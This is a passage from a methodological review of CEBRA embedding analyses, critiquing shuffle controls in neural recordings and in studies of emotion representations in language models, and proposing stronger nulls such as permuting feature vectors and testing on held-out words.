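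They trained on 70% of the data and decoded the label with a nearest-neighbour method. They also fitted CEBRA to the shuffled labels, so the comparison accounts for memorisation, unlike the amygdala study's permutations. Training was long enough for memorisation to matter. If each of the three trials in the data matrix contributed 3,000 rows, each training sample served as a reference about 16,000 times over 100,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024.

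However, the shuffle is probably too easy to beat. The researchers increased the sampling rate fourfold, to 100 samples per second, so most samples are interpolations between two measurements. Shuffling labels individually means that nearly identical samples get unrelated labels, which a network can memorise only by magnifying tiny differences between the samples. The real label rises gradually, so similar samples have similar labels and are easy to fit. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that networks fitted random labels faster on noise images than on photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another. Shifting the labels by a different random amount within each trial would make a fairer comparison.

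Kim and colleagues don't say in their methods whether they split the samples at random or cut the matrix once, and interpolation also makes this choice critical. With a random split, many test samples lie between two training samples and contain almost no new information. With a single cut, most of the third trial remains for testing.

They scored the predictions of both the original and the shuffled models against the real labels. If the shuffled model's decoder was also trained on shuffled labels, it would fail against the real ones however well the encoder had memorised the shuffled ones. If the decoder was trained on the real labels, the comparison would measure how much information about the trial remains in an encoder trained on the wrong labels. Scoring the shuffled model on held-out samples against shuffled labels would test whether the original result could arise by chance.

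### A refit null for the macaques

Parodi and colleagues ran several shuffle controls on the firing rates. They compared syllable decoding with 1,000 label permutations, and it was better than the permuted decoding at p < 0.01 in four of the five sessions. They compared height decoding with 100 permutations of blocks of labels. For the CEBRA decoding scores, they give only the nominal chance level.

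Above-chance decoding is not enough evidence when a label changes as slowly as height, because an unrelated slow signal can match it by luck, as in Harris's simulations. This is a particular concern for the first animal, which spent most of its three sessions resting and used less of the arena.

There are only 12 ways to arrange the label sequences across sessions without mixing the two animals, so session permutation cannot give a p-value below 0.08. Shifting the labels by several minutes within each session is more practical. The encoder and decoder would both be refitted in every fold. With two sets of training labels, five sessions and five folds, the real analysis needs 50 encoders, and 19 shifted datasets would need another 950. Training all of them is feasible at 5,000 steps each.

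The PCA decoder should be tested with the same shifts. It needs no encoder training, so the test could use hundreds of shifts. If both methods beat their nulls by similar margins, there would be strong evidence that the activity contains height information, and that evidence would not depend on the embedding.

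## Emotion labels and language-model features

In the macaque study, the encoders may have recovered height partly because horizontal position, a training label, predicts it. The same problem is more serious in *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained CEBRA to group words by emotion and found that the resulting map followed human ratings of how pleasant the words are. A word's emotion label strongly predicts how pleasant the word is, so a map like this could arise even if the language model's activations carried no information about emotion. An ordinary label shuffle would not reveal the problem, because it also breaks the link between the emotion labels and the ratings.

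### From word lists to an embedding

Wu and colleagues describe their method in detail in a 2025 preprint. They used two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and the inputs to CEBRA were features from sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, so each word becomes a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero.

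The labels are 26 emotions, including awe, boredom, fear, joy and nostalgia. The words come from Small World of Words, an experiment in which people read a cue word and gave three associations. For each emotion, Wu and colleagues collected every word people gave in response to the emotion's name and every cue that prompted someone to give that name. They report totals of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words. These totals seem inconsistent with the average list lengths of 289.9 and 241.1 words, because 26 lists averaging those lengths hold at most 7,537 and 6,269 words. A word can also belong to several lists, and Wu and colleagues don't explain in the preprint which label such a word received.

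The researchers also used the labels to help select the inputs. For each emotion, they took the ten listed words whose features were most similar to those of the emotion's name, kept every feature active for any of the ten, and pooled these features across all 26 emotions.

| Model | Language | Words | Words with human ratings | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | English | 9,215 | 7,178 | 8,249 |
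| Gemma, layer 9 | Chinese | 6,780 | 3,319 | 7,947 |
| Llama, layer 7 | English | 9,215 | 7,178 | 13,107 |
| Llama, layer 7 | Chinese | 6,780 | 3,319 | 16,886 |

Label-supervised CEBRA then compressed each of the four datasets to three dimensions over 50,000 training steps. With a batch size of 512, each English word would have served as a reference about 2,800 times.

Memorisation is a concern here, but slow drift and overlapping windows are not, because words have no order in time. Three of the four datasets have more features than words. If the words' feature vectors are linearly independent, even a linear map can send every word to any chosen point, so an encoder could sort the words by any labels. Wu and colleagues describe the boundaries between emotions in the embedding as diffuse, so the actual encoders didn't sort the words perfectly. This is some evidence against complete memorisation,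 but the boundaries could also be diffuse because three dimensions leave little room for 26 clusters and a word that belongs to two lists can't sit in both clusters.

### The correlations and the controls

The researchers compared the embeddings with large databases of human ratings of words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calm or agitated a state it evokes). Each of the three embedding dimensions correlated significantly with both ratings (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers show the sizes of the correlations only in a bar chart.

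With thousands of words, even weak correlations are statistically significant. If the correction covered 24 correlations (three dimensions, two ratings, two languages and two models), a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant in English and 0.07 in Chinese. Correlations with single dimensions also depend on the embedding's arbitrary orientation. A better statistic would be the share of variance in valence that all three dimensions explain together.

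Wu and colleagues ran their permutation tests on the original features. They permuted the emotion labels 1,000 times, each time recalculating three measures of how well the words cluster by emotion. They repeated this for both languages and for six combinations of layer and dictionary size in each model, making 72 tests. Every test gave p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 permutations allow.

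One of the three measures is the cross-validated accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the emotion from the features. In the table, accuracy is 68% on both Gemma datasets and 48% and 72% on the two Llama datasets, compared with about 4% for guessing among 26 equally common emotions. The classifier is tested on words it was not trained on, so these scores are good evidence that the features carry information about emotion categories. But the preprint does not specify which words were used in the test. If they were the ten words per emotion that the researchers had picked for their similarity to the emotion's name, the selection alone would produce some clustering, and permuting the labels afterwards would not reproduce that clustering.

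Another measure, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the spread of each cluster with its distance from the neighbour it overlaps most. Its values range from 2.92 to 4.28, so the combined spread of a typical emotion and that neighbour is at least about three times the distance between their centres. The emotions overlap heavily in the original features, and any sharper separation in the embedding comes from training on the labels.

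The preprint doesn't describe testing the embedding on held-out words or refitting encoders on permuted data. Its permutation tests therefore support the claim that the features differ between emotions, but they don't test whether valence and arousal organise the embedding.

### Permuting labels or permuting features

The missing control could permute either the labels or the feature vectors, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. When samples have no order, the choice doesn't affect the training loss, because both permutations produce random pairings. In *Dyadic Neural Dynamics*, the decoding scores after the two shuffles also differ by less than 0.01, but that study compared the embedding only with the labels used to train it. Wu and colleagues compare theirs with ratings, a third variable, so the choice can matter.

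Suppose there are only two emotions, joy and grief, each with the same number of words. The mean valence is 8 for joy words and 2 for grief words, with a standard deviation of 1 within each emotion. The features are pure noise, but the encoder memorises the label of every word and puts the joy words at +1 and the grief words at −1.

The covariance between position and valence is then 3. The positions have a standard deviation of 1, and valence has one of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}$, so the correlation is

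$$r=\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}}\approx0.95 .$$

This correlation comes entirely from people associating pleasant words with joy and unpleasant words with grief, not from the language model.

If the researcher permutes the emotion labels and retrains the encoder, it memorises the new labels just as well. Each cluster now holds a random mixture of joy and grief words, so the correlation between position and valence drops to about zero. Compared with this null, a correlation of 0.95 looks like overwhelming evidence of valence in the language model.

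Permuting the feature vectors instead might give the word "party" the features of "funeral", but "party" keeps its joy label and high rating. The encoder learns to map those features to the joy cluster, and the correlation is 0.95 again. This null correctly shows that the real result requires no information from the language model.

| Permuted across words | Link that survives | Correlation for a memorising encoder |
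|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 0.95 |
| Emotion labels | Features and ratings | About 0 |
| Feature vectors | Emotion labels and ratings | 0.95 |
| Ratings | Features and emotion labels | About 0 |

Permuting the ratings takes the least compute because it requires no new training, but it has the same weakness as permuting the labels. The p-values for the embedding dimensions share this weakness, because a significance test for an ordinary correlation also assumes that ratings are unrelated to position.

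### How far the toy case carries over to 26 emotions

With only two emotions, any separation of the labels also separates them by valence. Separating 26 emotions by valence requires the encoder to place pleasant emotions near one another as well, which the loss does not encourage if the features are noise.

If the encoder memorises 26 equally common labels and places their clusters at random, the three dimensions explain on average 3/25, or 12%, of the variance in mean valence between emotions. If emotion accounts for 60% of the variance in valence across words, the three dimensions together explain about 7% of the variance across words. A typical correlation between valence and a single dimension is then about 0.15, which is well below 0.95 but three times the threshold for significance in English. A single correlation would exceed the significance threshold about three-quarters of the time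 in English and two-thirds of the time in Chinese.

All 24 correlations would rarely exceed it together by chance, so the emotions in the real embeddings probably aren't arranged at random. The language model's features are the obvious explanation, but the word lists could also produce this arrangement. If "party" is on the lists for both joy and excitement, it may have entered training once under each label. Both entries have the same features, so the encoder puts them at the same point, and training pulls the two clusters towards it. Emotions that share many associations would then end up as neighbours because of what people wrote in the word-association experiment. If feature vectors were permuted across distinct words, both entries for "party" would still share one vector, so encoders refitted to the permuted data would show how large this effect is.

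### A test with held-out words

A better test would hold out a fifth of the words. Repeated entries for one word should stay on the same side of the split, and so should related words such as "happy" and "happiness", for the same reason that neighbouring time bins should. The ten words per emotion that determine the input features would come only from the training words. After training the encoder, the researcher would fit a regression from the three dimensions to valence on the training words, then use it to predict the valence of the held-out words.

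Permuting the feature vectors and repeating the whole procedure should bring the held-out correlation down to about zero, because an encoder that has only memorised the training words can place new ones no better than chance. Nineteen permutations of each of the four datasets would require 76 extra encoders.

On held-out words, refitting on permuted labels tests whether learning the true emotion labels helps an encoder bring out valence. The features still belong to the right words, so an encoder trained on permuted labels may pass on some information about valence, much as a random projection would. If encoders trained on the true labels do no better, the features carry valence but the emotion labels added nothing.

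A high held-out correlation still wouldn't show that the embedding represents valence rather than emotion category. An encoder that identified only the emotion category of a new word would score 0.95 in the toy case. A researcher can distinguish the two only if valence varies within an emotion, as it does for surprise, which covers both gifts and accidents. The researcher can then subtract each emotion's mean from the ratings and from the embedding coordinates, and test whether the remaining differences are related.

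| What the features carry | Training words | Held-out words | Held-out words, within an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about emotion | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| The emotion category only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The category and finer valence | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The null for the last column permutes the ratings among held-out words that have the same emotion. The features keep their emotion labels, so the encoder needs no retraining and thousands of permutations are feasible.

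A correlation of zero within emotions could mean that the language model lacks information about finer differences in valence or that CEBRA removed it. For discrete labels, the best possible encoder retains only the probability of each emotion given a word's features, so it discards differences in valence that don't affect those probabilities. Running the same within-emotion test on the original features would distinguish the two explanations.

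### Predicting ratings and steering the output

Two other analyses in the study give stronger evidence, and neither uses the CEBRA embedding. In one, Wu and colleagues predicted human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words directly from the features, using an ensemble of decision trees. They trained on four fifths of the words, tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They then shuffled the test words' ratings 10,000 times, which gave a significance threshold of at most 0.01 for the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Shuffling after training is valid because the test words were held out. One version used the complete dictionary, so it also avoids selecting features by emotion label.

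Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as the complete dictionary, and features in neither set did significantly worse. In the smaller Gemma dictionary for layer 9, the two groups are similar in size (5,662 shared features and 5,850 in neither set). However, the features in neither set were inactive for every word used to choose the sets, so they may be inactive for most words. A fairer comparison would match the groups by how often their features are active.

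Models trained on one language also predicted ratings in the other, though less accurately. This test used only words that appear in both databases. If a model is trained on the English rating of "happy" and tested on its Chinese translation, it might succeed just by matching the two words. Leaving both words of each translation pair out of training when testing on that pair would give a clearer test of a shared code for valence.

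In the other analysis, Wu and colleagues changed the models' behaviour. They built a steering vector for an emotion from its most characteristic features and added it to the activations while the model wrote sentences built around 400 neutral words. A separate classifier judged the emotion of each sentence. As they increased the vector's strength, the score for the target emotion rose steadily in both models, while the scores for other emotions generally fell. Unlike a correlation, this is causal evidence that the features affect emotional tone. Steering was less precise for some of the subtler emotions. For example, a vector for confusion changed a sentence about a Nobel laureate's joy into one about loneliness.

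Anthropic (2026) similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotion concepts causally influence its outputs. Both results could hold even if valence and arousal were not the main axes of the representation, since a model could have a separate direction for each emotion that influences its outputs without arranging those directions by pleasantness.

Methods that don't train on emotion labels are more informative about the arrangement. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped emotions from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match the measured dissimilarities. The maps agreed significantly with human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. These 53 results are far from independent, because neighbouring layers have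 similar activations, but the agreement can't be a product of contrastive training, which the method doesn't use.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) looked for the two axes directly by deriving a vector for each emotion, having the model rate the emotion's valence and arousal, and fitting a regression from the vectors to those ratings. The correlations reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Predictions for emotions left out of the regression are a better measure, because a regression on several components can closely fit a limited set of emotions even without a general pattern. Valence was the dominant dimension of the vectors, while arousal was spread over several weaker ones. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that valence is easier to predict. Together, these results make it likely that language models represent valence, even without evidence from the CEBRA embedding.

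### An artificial network that tracks its position

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) used CEBRA as a secondary check on a navigation network. They trained an agent with 512 recurrent units to move along a simulated track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials nothing marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position by adding up its speed over time. The first two principal components of its activity formed a loop that followed the track, and they report similar low-dimensional representations with CEBRA.

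They fitted a separate CEBRA model at each phase of training but describe no shuffled or synthetic control for these models. Their methods also don't give CEBRA's settings, so it is unclear whether the encoder received location as a label. If it did, the labels could have imposed a loop, as in the rat study. Even without labels, some looping is expected because the agent returns to the start after every trial.

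The main support comes from an intervention on the principal components. Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at their normal values for one place on the track and let the rest of the activity vary. When that place was far from the reward zone, the agent didn't stop anywhere. When it was at or just before the zone, the agent stopped all along the track. This is more direct evidence than any shuffle could give that the network uses these components to decide where to stop. The intervention makes the CEBRA embedding largely unnecessary for the argument, though it doesn't validate the embedding.

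Researchers can also run a null control on an artificial network that is impossible in an animal. They can record every input the trained agent receives, feed the same sequence to an untrained copy, and fit a new encoder to the copy's activity. One of the agent's inputs signals whether it is on the open track or in the enclosed zones at either end, so even an untrained network's activity would have some rhythm from lap to lap. The embeddings from early in training come close to this control, but the agent moved and stopped differently then, so its inputs also differed. Replaying identical inputs would isolate the part of the loop that depends on what the network learned.
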